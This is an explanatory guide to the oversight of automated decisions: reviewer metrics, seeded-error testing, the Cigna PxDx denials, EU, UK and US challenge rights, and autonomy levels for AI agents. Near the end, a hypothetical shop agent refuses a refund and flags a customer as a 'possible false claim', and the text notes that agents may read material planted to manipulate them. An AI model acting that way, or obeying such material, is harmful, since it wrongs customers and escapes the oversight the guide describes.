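A second reviewer also helps less than it seems, because two people who see the same screen tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer missed 40% of the 200 wrong declines and their misses were independent, both would miss only 16%, or 32, and the second reviewer would prevent 48 wrong declines a month. But suppose that 30% of the errors, or 60, don't show in the file. With the same 40% miss rate, each reviewer misses those 60 and about 14% of the other 140. Together they miss the 60 and about 2% of the 140, or about 63 in total, so the second reviewer prevents about 17 wrong declines a month. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study, two-person crews did no better than individuals.

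Adding a second reviewer can also increase wrongful overrides. If either reviewer can overturn a decline, and each independently overturns 5% of correct declines, together they overturn 9.75%. A second reviewer therefore helps most if she has different information, such as from a phone call with the applicant, and if someone settles cases where the two disagree.

Many organisations send only overrides to a second reviewer. Reviewers then learn that disagreeing with the system brings scrutiny and agreeing doesn't. The second review also can't catch the errors they missed, because those are in the files where they agreed with the system. The lender could instead spend 60 hours a month on second reviews of 150 overrides and 150 agreements, chosen at random, without telling the second reviewer which is which.

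The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a highly confident system. A tie-breaker between two people is easy to defend. A senior credit officer who works for neither sales nor the model team could read both sets of reasons and decide within a day. The procedure should specify what the customer has in the meantime, so that a disagreement between employees doesn't leave someone without a card for a week.

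Escalation needs more care when a reviewer disagrees with a confident system. The model may well be right, so a second look could prevent a bad loan. But if every such override goes to a senior officer, the reviewer no longer has the authority to change the outcome, and the ICO includes that authority in its criteria for meaningful involvement. The lender could let the reviewer's override take effect at once up to 1,000 euros and involve the senior officer only above that amount.

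The lender should keep both answers, whoever settles the case. The Dutch regulator has criticised the country's tax authority, the Belastingdienst, because meaningful human intervention didn't always follow an automated selection, or the tax authority couldn't yet show that it had. A lender that records only the final outcome is just as exposed to that criticism, even if two people debated the case at length.

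### A system that keeps needing rescue

A review team that catches a model's errors can keep a bad model in use. The EDPS warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and the organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into production.

The EDPS doesn't define "frequent", and a raw count of interventions can mislead. The lender's 2,000 referrals aren't corrections of the model's mistakes, because the model is designed to refer those cases. An override doesn't always mean the model was wrong, either. In the earlier example, staff overturned 120 wrong declines and 190 correct ones, so more of the 310 overrides were reviewer errors than model errors. Someone has to check a sample of overrides before the lender blames the model or the reviewers.

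Reviewing 4,000 declines costs 24,000 euros a month, or 200 euros for each of the 120 wrong refusals that staff prevent. If 40 of the 200 wrong refusals happen because the software misreads one line on a payslip, correcting the software prevents all 40 every month, including the 16 that reviewers would have missed.

The lender can't use the referral formula to decide when to withdraw a model, because the formula sends every case above the threshold to review, however high *p* is. If 30% of the model's decisions about self-employed applicants are wrong, each review is easily worth its 6 euros, but reviewers who miss 40% of the errors still leave 12 wrong decisions in every 100. The lender would do better to hide the model's recommendations and have staff decide those applications themselves until the provider has repaired the model.

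## Measuring whether the review works

The override rate, the share of reviewed cases that end in an override, is the easiest aspect of human review to measure, but it proves little by itself. Suppose two teams each review 6,000 cases, and the system proposed the wrong outcome in 300 of each team's cases.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcomes caught | 180 | 60 |
| Correct outcomes overturned | 57 | 177 |
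| All overrides | 237 | 237 |
| Override rate | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 177 | 417 |

Without review, 300 outcomes would be wrong. Team A's review reduces that number to 177, while team B's raises it to 417. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the two teams were equally good.

Very high and very low override rates are both ambiguous. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that almost no overrides may mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers rely on it too much. Many overrides may mean that the system is badly calibrated, training is poor, the screen is confusing or the task is too complex for the system.

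### Five more useful indicators

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposed outcomes that reviewers correct. It is 60% for team A and 20% for team B. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct proposed outcomes that reviewers overturn. It is 1% for team A (57 of 5,700) and 3.1% for team B. An ordinary case log isn't enough to calculate either rate, because it doesn't record which proposed outcomes were wrong.

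The other three measures need less preparation. Review time is how long a reviewer actively works on a case before deciding it. Agreement between reviewers is how often two people who independently decide the same case reach the same outcome. The reversal rate on challenge is the share of challenged decisions that the organisation or an outside body changes.

| Indicator | A low value may mean | A high value may mean | Check next |
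|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Reviewers defer to the system, or the file doesn't show the error | Reviewers are good, or the test errors are too obvious | Which kinds of error they miss |
| Wrongful override rate | Reviewers judge well, or hardly ever disagree | Reviewers distrust the system or apply rules of their own | The catch rate for the same period, and the reasons for a sample of overrides |
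| Review time | Easy cases, a good screen or rubber-stamping | Hard cases, a poor screen, or files left open over lunch | Which documents reviewers opened |
| Agreement | Hard cases or an unclear policy | Shared skill, shared mistakes, or everyone following the system | Whether they still agree when the recommendation is hidden |
| Reversal rate | Sound decisions, or colleagues who back each other up | Faulty decisions, or few challengers with strong cases | How many customers challenged, and whether they sent new evidence |

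When a measure changes, it helps to check first what else changed around that date. If the catch rate falls in the month after a model update, the reviewers may be as careful as before but the new model's errors harder to see. A rise in wrongful overrides just after a publicised failure suggests that reviewers have become too suspicious. Shorter reviews after a new screen is introduced are an improvement only if the catch rate doesn't fall. If agreement drops when new staff join, the lender should compare how new and existing staff interpret the credit policy. A jump in reversals may come from one faulty rule, or from a consumer group that has started helping people challenge decisions.

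Two reviewers who accept nearly every decision will usually agree, even if they choose which cases to override at random. If each overrides 4% of cases at random, they agree 92.3% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For reviewers who agree on 95% of cases, kappa is (0.95 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. In that example, both reviewers overrode the same 1.5% of cases and exactly one of them overrode another 5%, so they mostly disagree about which outcomes are wrong, which is what the lender wanted to know.

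The reversal rate covers only decisions that people challenge. If 40 of 4,000 refused applicants challenge the decision and 20 win, the rate is 50%. That doesn't mean half of all refusals were wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to challenge. It also doesn't mean the other 3,960 refusals were right, just because nobody challenged them.

### Review time as evidence: Cigna

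A dispute over Cigna, a large American health insurer, shows what review time can prove. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published in March 2023 by the news organisation ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. When the two don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs off the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

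Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

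Dividing a reviewer's working hours by the number of cases they closed gives a rough check that doesn't depend on the disputed average. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to a company spreadsheet that ProPublica saw. Working 40 hours a week on nothing else, the doctor would have had about ten seconds per claim. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about these numbers, so they could also be disputed. If they are right, the doctor could have compared two codes with a policy but couldn't have read the patients' records. Any organisation can do the same calculation for its own reviewers.

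Short reviews don't prove that the denials were wrong. Cigna argues that PxDx identified claims it had a right to deny, and a glance may be enough to confirm that codes don't match. But the list of codes may itself be wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the refusal seven months after the test.

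If van Terheyden had stopped after the internal appeal, his denial would have counted as sound in Cigna's reversal rate. Most patients don't appeal at all. In one company document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000.

Cigna's doctors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which could encourage the same haste as Robodebt's targets.

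The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) concerns a lawsuit that members of Cigna's health plans filed in July 2023. The judge dismissed their claim for the benefits themselves but let some of them continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links the ruling to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

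Six named plaintiffs brought the case, and two remained after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) in August. On 30 October those two asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Subject to the judge's approval, the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs until 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether the reviews were adequate may be a long way off.

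### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a test case with a known wrong output, which the organisation puts among a reviewer's ordinary work to see whether she notices. The lender could run a test like this:

1. Choose the errors. Complaints and past corrections suggest realistic ones, such as a misread payslip, another person's credit file or a limit that the customer can't afford. The lender also includes test cases with correct proposals, to measure wrongful overrides.
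2. Build the files. Staff invent the applicants, or take closed cases and remove everything that could identify a customer. Two senior credit officers write down the right outcome beforehand, and drop any case on which they disagree.
3. Keep the files away from real customers. Each one carries a marker, invisible to reviewers, that blocks letters, cards and credit-agency searches and keeps the case out of the model's training data. Before the test, staff put one file through the whole process and confirm that nothing goes out.
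4. Mix them into the queue. Fifty test cases among 6,000 real ones is under 1%, too few to change how people work. Reviewers know that the lender runs tests, but not when or with which cases.
5. Record the outcome, the reason and the time. If a reviewer approves a wrongly declined applicant without noticing the misread payslip, she got the outcome right but didn't catch the error.
6. Clean up. Staff check that every test case has stayed inside the system, remove them all from the business figures, and show reviewers what they missed.

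Fifty cases at 12 minutes each take ten hours, which the lender has to add to the staffing plan so that real applicants don't wait longer. The EDPS recommends tests like these only where they don't affect individuals or make operators perform worse.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, but another 50 would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

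(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 30 errors caught out of 50, this gives a range of about 46% to 72%. If the team catches 25 the next month, the manager shouldn't announce a decline, because chance could easily produce a difference of five. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take around 370 seeded errors, or 74 hours of review. Combining several months of results takes less work, provided that the model and the procedure haven't changed.

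The result also depends on which errors the lender plants. In the published experiments, people caught most misspelt figures and missed most broken rules, so a test full of misspellings would overstate how well any team reviews. The lender should report the catch rate for each kind of error instead of the average.

### Deciding a random sample again

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, the lender can take a random sample of finished cases and have an experienced person decide each one again from the original documents, without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person settles the case without knowing who made which, because the second decision may be the wrong one. These cases involve real customers, so the lender also has to correct any wrong outcome it finds.

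Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 cases does not rule out a true error rate near 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 random cases without an error is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.049, or about one in twenty. Among the lender's 14,000 monthly approvals, a 1% rate would mean 140 wrong ones. As a rule of thumb, after zero errors in *n* cases the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

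The EDPS suggests a defined sampling rate, such as 10% of the logs, with both positive and negative outcomes in the sample. A fixed percentage is simple to audit but gives uneven precision, because precision depends mostly on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on their share of the total. Ten per cent of 14,000 approvals is 1,400 cases, and finding no errors in them would put the error rate below about 0.2%. Ten per cent of 200 high-stakes decisions is only 20 cases, and finding no errors would still allow a rate of 14%. Reviewers therefore need to decide a larger share of cases again when the decisions are rarer and more serious.

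The lender can estimate the catch rate without seeding by using the 150 overrides and 150 agreements it already gives to a second reviewer each month, if it weights them correctly. For team B, the second reviewer would find about 112 of the 150 overrides wrong, and about 6 of the 150 agreements. Pooling the two samples would give an error rate of 39%, when the true rate is 7%, because overrides make up half the sample but only 4% of the cases. The lender should instead multiply each group's error rate by the number of cases in that group. Six wrong agreements in 150 suggest about 230 among all 5,763, and the override sample suggests that the team caught about 60 real errors, so the catch rate is near 20%.

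This estimate is rough. Six errors in 150 cases give an interval of about 2% to 8%, so the catch rate could be from about 11% to 36%, even if the figure of 60 were exact. It still shows that team B isn't nearly as good as team A.

### Which customers and which reviewers

Reviewers may catch most errors overall but miss most of those affecting one group of customers. Suppose 12 of the 50 seeded errors involve self-employed applicants, and reviewers catch 4 of those (33%) and 26 of the other 38 (68%). With only 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the self-employed catch rate runs from 14% to 61%, so the true gap might be much smaller. The lender should seed more errors of this kind next month before drawing a conclusion, and meanwhile check whether the screen shows self-employed income clearly.

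Wrongful overrides need the same breakdown, because reviewers may overturn good decisions more readily for some groups. The lender may not hold data on nationality or religion, and the law restricts how it can use some of this data, but it can compare age bands, regions and types of employment. It can also create pairs of test cases that are identical except for the applicant's name, and give each version to a different reviewer. If reviewers treat the two versions differently over many pairs, the name is probably influencing them.

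Results for individual reviewers are even easier to misread. Suppose ten reviewers each get five seeded errors a month, and each has a true catch rate of 60%. In any month, there is a 60% chance that at least one of them will catch one error or none. A manager who disciplines the worst performer each month would mostly be punishing people for bad luck. Over a year, each reviewer would see 60 seeded errors, which is enough to identify somebody who needs help but not to rank the team.

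### Wrongful approvals

If staff review only the applications the model declines, every override turns a decline into an approval. The lender will collect evidence that the model is too strict but none that it is too lenient. If the lender uses these overrides to adjust the cut-off score, it can only make the cut-off more lenient.

Suppose staff catch 120 of 200 wrong declines a month, a catch rate of 60%. If 2% of the 14,000 automatic approvals are also wrong, that adds 280 errors, and staff catch 120 of 480, or 25%. Missed payments will eventually reveal some of the 280, but not those where the customer struggles but keeps paying.

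The 300 random approvals that the lender already adds to the queue would contain about six of these errors. Whoever reassesses those approvals has to check whether the customer can afford the limit, as well as whether they are likely to repay. The seeded errors should also include unaffordable approvals, because a reviewer who has spent months looking for wrongly refused applicants may have stopped looking for other kinds of error.

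### When to act

The lender should decide how it will respond to each kind of bad result before it sees any results, because delay is easy to justify afterwards. The triggers below are examples, and no regulator prescribes them.

| Finding | Check first | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate below 60% on errors that the file shows | Did reviewers have 12 minutes a case and the right documents? | Retrain reviewers, then plant the same kinds of error again |
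| More errors in one band of scores than the referral formula tolerates | Does a second sample from that band agree? | Change the referral threshold so that those cases go to a person |
| More than 2% wrong among automatic outcomes for one customer group | Is there a single cause that the provider can repair within days? | Lower the permitted level for that group, so that a person approves or decides |
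| The same serious fault in several customers' cases, or a test case that affects a real customer | How many others could it affect? | Stop the system for those cases at once, then investigate |

The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after a failure. If reviewers miss an error because their screen doesn't show the payslip, retraining them won't help, even though it is the cheapest response and therefore the most tempting. DLA Piper similarly says that repeated successful appeals should lead to fixing the process as well as correcting the individual decisions.

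The staffing plan has to change whenever the threshold does. Another 500 referred approvals a month would take 100 more hours, or nearly one more reviewer.

Lowering the level of automation by putting more cases through team B's approval would make things worse, because its reviewers do more harm than the system would do alone. Removing the review would reduce that harm, but the lender's own rule forbids this for high-stakes refusals, and the law may too. The lender could instead hide the recommendation, which would move the work to level 1, where staff decide for themselves. Before doing so, it should have the reviewers decide a test set without the system, as the EDPS recommends doing periodically. If they do badly there as well, the lender needs different reviewers or much better training.

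Stopping the software shouldn't wait for a narrow confidence interval. If five nurses are refused because the software misread the same line of their payslips, that is too few cases for a useful percentage, but enough to show that the fault exists and will recur.

It is also better not to give reviewers an override target. A team that must override 4% of cases can meet the target by overturning cases arbitrarily, and its figures would look exactly like team B's.

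## Handling customers' challenges

A refused applicant may know something that neither the model nor the reviewer could see in the file, such as that a recorded debt isn't hers. Unless she can tell the lender, the mistake will probably stand. She may want four different things:

- to be told that software made the decision, what it decided and how to object;
- to receive an explanation of the reasons;
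- to give her own account, with any evidence the lender didn't have;
- to have a person decide again.

Human review, an explanation and a chance to comment are not substitutes for one another. If a customer asks for a person and gets a longer explanation, nobody has looked at her case. If she gets a comment box but no reasons for the decision, she has to guess what to write.

### What EU and UK law require

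When a company relies on a contract or explicit consent to make a significant decision solely by automated means, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires it at least to let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation instead, that law must lay down the safeguards. The invented lender automatically approves 14,000 customers each month. Article 22(3) covers these customers, some of whom may want to contest their limit.

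Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention a right to an explanation. Only recital 71 does, and recitals, which form the regulation's preamble, aren't binding by themselves. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether customers had such a right.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Article 22C requires a company to give the customer information about the decision and to enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Ministers can add safeguards or set rules on how and when companies must provide them.

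The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of its draft guidance, says this information should be about the customer's own case, so repeating the privacy notice isn't enough. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. When the lender gives her the decision, it should also tell her how to object.

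The ICO also distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while a decision is being made, from human *intervention*, which the customer can request afterwards. Spot checks don't count as intervention because the customer can't start them.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court settled much of the argument about explaining automated decisions in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as too weak. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency claimed a trade secret and lost in court in 2019, but still gave her no further information.

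The information the customer received was also hard to reconcile with the refusal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. A customer in that position can't sensibly contest the refusal because she doesn't know the real reason for it.

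The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to personal data, gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. A complicated system doesn't excuse a company from this duty.

The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could write, for example, "We would have approved your application if your credit file had not contained a default." It should test such a statement by removing the default from her data and rerunning the version of the model that produced the refusal. If the lender would still have refused her because of low income, the statement is false, and she will waste time trying to resolve the default.

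A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling doesn't oblige every lender to publish its model, but it rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

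### The AI Act and American refusal notices

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human made the decision. It applies if a deployer used the output of a listed high-risk system, such as a credit model. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't require it to decide again. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most for decisions like the lender's staff-approved declines.

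The start date is not entirely clear. *Article 86*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act, gives 2 August 2026. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, explains that the AI omnibus kept this general date but moved the rules for classifying listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that nobody can claim the right until those rules apply, but it would gain little, because it must be able to explain its automated decisions anyway.

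Borrowers may have further rights under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which provides for an explanation and human review when a credit assessment involves automated processing. Member states implement the directive through national law, so the lender has to check the rules in each country where it lends.

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" isn't specific enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy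 and dispute errors. A lender should check the current text of both sets of rules before copying a template.

| | Which decisions | Told | Explanation | Own account | Person decides again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated and significant | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes |
| UK, Article 22C | Solely automated and significant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant and harmful, using a listed high-risk system | No separate right | Yes, on request | No | No |
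| US credit notices | Refused credit, whoever decided | Yes | Main reasons | Only to dispute errors in the credit report | No |

The American notice reaches people who would never think to ask for an explanation, which is an advantage over a right to request one. Its weakness is that an applicant whose credit file is accurate but misleading has no right to have a lender's employee hear their explanation.

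### A procedure for challenges

The lender should offer everyone it refuses the same procedure for challenging the decision. Otherwise, it must determine whether the first review was meaningful before it can consider a complaint.

1. Accept the challenge in any form. The customer doesn't need to name a legal right, and "I have never had an account with that company" is enough. Staff record the date it arrived.
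2. Set the deadline. The GDPR and the ICO's draft both allow one month from receipt, and two more for complex or multiple requests if the lender tells the customer within the first month and explains the delay. The lender could aim for five working days in ordinary cases.
3. Limit the harm while she waits.
4. Choose a reviewer who took no part in the first decision. The ICO asks for someone qualified, with authority to change the outcome, but doesn't explicitly ask for someone new. A person who approved a refusal last week has an obvious reason to defend it.
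5. Collect the evidence. The reviewer needs the original data as well as whatever the customer sends, and asks for a missing document before rejecting the challenge.
6. Give a reasoned answer. The reviewer states the outcome, how she treated each piece of new evidence, and where the customer can complain next.
7. Look for other customers affected by the same cause and correct their cases too.

A month is far too long to wait for someone who has lost their income or access to their wages. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, on the deactivated drivers: "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income". A bank that needs to keep an account frozen could still let the customer pay rent and buy food. A platform could let a driver keep working while it investigates a low rating, though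 probably not an alleged assault.

Interim relief is different for a refused card, because issuing the card early could leave the customer with a debt she can't afford. The lender can instead keep her application open so she doesn't have to start again. Under the GDPR, she can also ask the lender to restrict its use of any data whose accuracy she disputes while it checks the data.

### Someone else's default

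Suppose the lender rejects Anna Weber's application on 2 March. It writes to her that the main reason was an unpaid phone bill of 2,400 euros and that she would have been approved without it. A reviewer had spent the usual 12 minutes on her file, and the default looked genuine.

On 5 March Anna replies that she has never been a customer of that phone company. She encloses a copy of her identity card and proof of her previous addresses. The same day, the lender marks the default as disputed, so that no other system uses it against her, and assigns a second reviewer. The lender must answer by 5 April.

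The second reviewer compares Anna's documents with the agency's record. The date of birth on the default is five years earlier than Anna's. The reviewer phones the agency, which confirms that the record belongs to another woman with the same name and postcode. The reviewer ignores the default and assesses the rest of the application. Anna earns 2,600 euros a month, spends 1,900 and has missed no payments, so the reviewer approves the card with a limit of 1,000 euros.

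The reviewer answers Anna on 9 March, explaining that the lender used another woman's record, has removed it from Anna's file and has approved her application. The reviewer gives no further details about the other woman, whose debt the lender has already disclosed to Anna. The privacy team has to deal with that disclosure separately.

The lender's software had matched customers by name and postcode and ignored the date of birth. Staff search the 120,000 applications from the last six months and find 90 with conflicting dates of birth. Checking them takes 18 hours at 12 minutes each. In 35 cases, the software had used the wrong person's file. The lender had refused 22 of those applicants and approved the other 13, some of whom may have serious debts that were not in their namesake's file. The lender reconsiders all 35 without waiting for complaints and changes the matching rule.

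If the agency itself had mixed up the two women's records, approving Anna's card wouldn't be enough, because the next lender would see the same default. The first lender should also report the error to the agency and tell Anna how to have her record corrected.

### Why running the model again isn't enough

If the lender had simply rerun the model on Anna's data, she would have received the same score and the same refusal. Rerunning it without the default would probably have produced an approval, but someone first had to work out that the default wasn't hers, which the model couldn't detect from the file.

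The difference between rerunning an automated decision and having a person review it is greater when the data are correct. An applicant who missed three payments while in hospital can't ask the lender to delete them, because she did miss them. A rerun will penalise her again, and only a reviewer can take the reason into account.

A reviewer may use a new score as one piece of evidence. Under the ICO's draft, though, she should take the customer's evidence into account and assess any reconsidered decision before the lender applies it. A screen that reads "model confirms decline" above a single button doesn't let her do that. The log should record which documents she opened and how she dealt with the customer's argument.

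### What a later review can't repair

An automated decision is still automated if the customer can appeal it to a person, though some companies treat an appeals desk as proof that people make their decisions. The right to human review in Article 22(3) applies to decisions that were automated in the first place. If offering that review made a decision human, every company that offered it would be exempt from the rule requiring it.

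The UK Act's rules for the police make the same separation. The police can sometimes withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. The Act treats the reconsideration as a separate event, and the original decision remains solely automated.

Uber responded to its fine by saying that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute suspensions, Reuters reports. However, the Dutch authority found no human intervention in the decisions it penalised, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Even with a good appeals process, a company in the EU should make sure that an exception under Article 22(2) covers the original decision.

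### Why few challenges don't mean few errors

Suppose the lender's reviewers miss 80 wrong refusals a month. If a quarter of those applicants realise something is wrong, and a fifth of that group write in, the lender receives four justified challenges. If vaguer letters mean only one applicant in ten realises, it receives fewer than two, although it still makes 80 mistakes.

Clearer letters lead to more justified challenges. If half of the 80 wrongly refused customers recognise the error and two-fifths of those object, the lender receives 16 justified challenges. A manager with a target for reducing complaints would see this as a failure, even though the lender can now correct four times as many wrong refusals.

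Many customers will never complain, even if the letter is clear. Some get a card elsewhere, and some assume the computer must be right. The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change challenged decisions. To learn about customers who don't challenge decisions, the lender could also phone 50 randomly chosen refused applicants a month and ask what they think the reason was and whether it is true.

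## Setting limits for AI agents that deal with customers

The invented lender's model turns one application into one score, so the lender can chart the whole process. An AI agent has no fixed sequence of steps because it chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. The ICO's current definition, quoted in National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), covers systems built on a large language model that have tools, memory and some autonomy in using them to complete a task. A tool is anything that lets the agent look something up or change something, such as a search of past orders or a payment command.

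Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI agent that a £40 kettle arrived broken and a £180 coat never came. The agent looks up both orders and refunds the kettle. It then finds the courier's photo of a parcel on a doorstep, refuses to refund the coat, and adds the note "possible false claim" to her account. The agent has made three customer decisions in one conversation, including the note, which may count against her next time. If she had mentioned the coat first, the agent might have sent a replacement without looking for the photo.

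A shop should set a level of automation for each kind of action its agent can take, because a single level for the whole agent would not describe how those actions differ. The shop can't list every way a conversation might go, but it can list the agent's tools and what each one does to a customer. This works only if the tools are specific. Some agents operate a computer and browser as a person would, and nobody can write a complete list of what they might do.

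### Whose role the levels grade

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user:

1. *Operator.* The user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
2. *Collaborator.* Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. *Consultant.* The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
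4. *Approver.* The agent turns to the user only in specified risky situations.
5. *Observer.* The agent acts alone and the user can only monitor it.

A business can treat an AI agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult somebody before each action, while a simple one that runs calculations all day without supervision has a lot. So a shop that buys a better model doesn't have to give it more freedom.

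Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts scales by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. On one scale of the agent's role, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

The word "user" also causes a problem for customer-service teams, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, normally the customer. If the agent asks a customer, "Shall I refund the card ending in 12?", she is the approver. Her answer may prevent a mistake, but no employee has seen the case, and she cannot approve a refund that the agent has refused.

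The shop therefore needs to grade what its own staff do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale by Feng and colleagues and requires stricter controls at higher levels. This is reasonable for deciding which agents to examine first, but an agent with an employee as "approver" pays some refunds alone (level 4 on the five-level automation scale used for the lender) and waits for permission to pay others (level 2).

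### What the agent is able to do

Singapore's government launched a framework in January 2026 to guide organisations that deploy AI agents. The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. It separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. An agent that follows detailed instructions but has access to payments and customer accounts can do much more damage than one that works alone but can only read orders.

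IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' levels into four degrees of human involvement. In the strictest, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. In the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. In the loosest, nobody approves actions, though staff may audit them afterwards.

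An organisation chooses between these by considering how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. Harm depends partly on whether the agent can change data and whether anyone can reverse the change. Mistakes become more likely when the task is complex, the agent chooses its own steps, or it reads material from outside the organisation, which may contain instructions meant to manipulate it. IMDA also points out that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent does. For example, a shop that refunds every unopened item within 30 days can apply that rule without an agent.

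In one of IMDA's case studies, a company graded actions instead of agents. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It takes no action on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

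The case study reports savings but no error rates, and its requests come from the company's own staff, who can ask a colleague for help if a password reset fails. A customer wrongly refused a refund may have no one to turn to except the same agent, so a shop should be slower to put refusals in the automatic group.

### What the UK regulator expects

The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects an agent's autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions.

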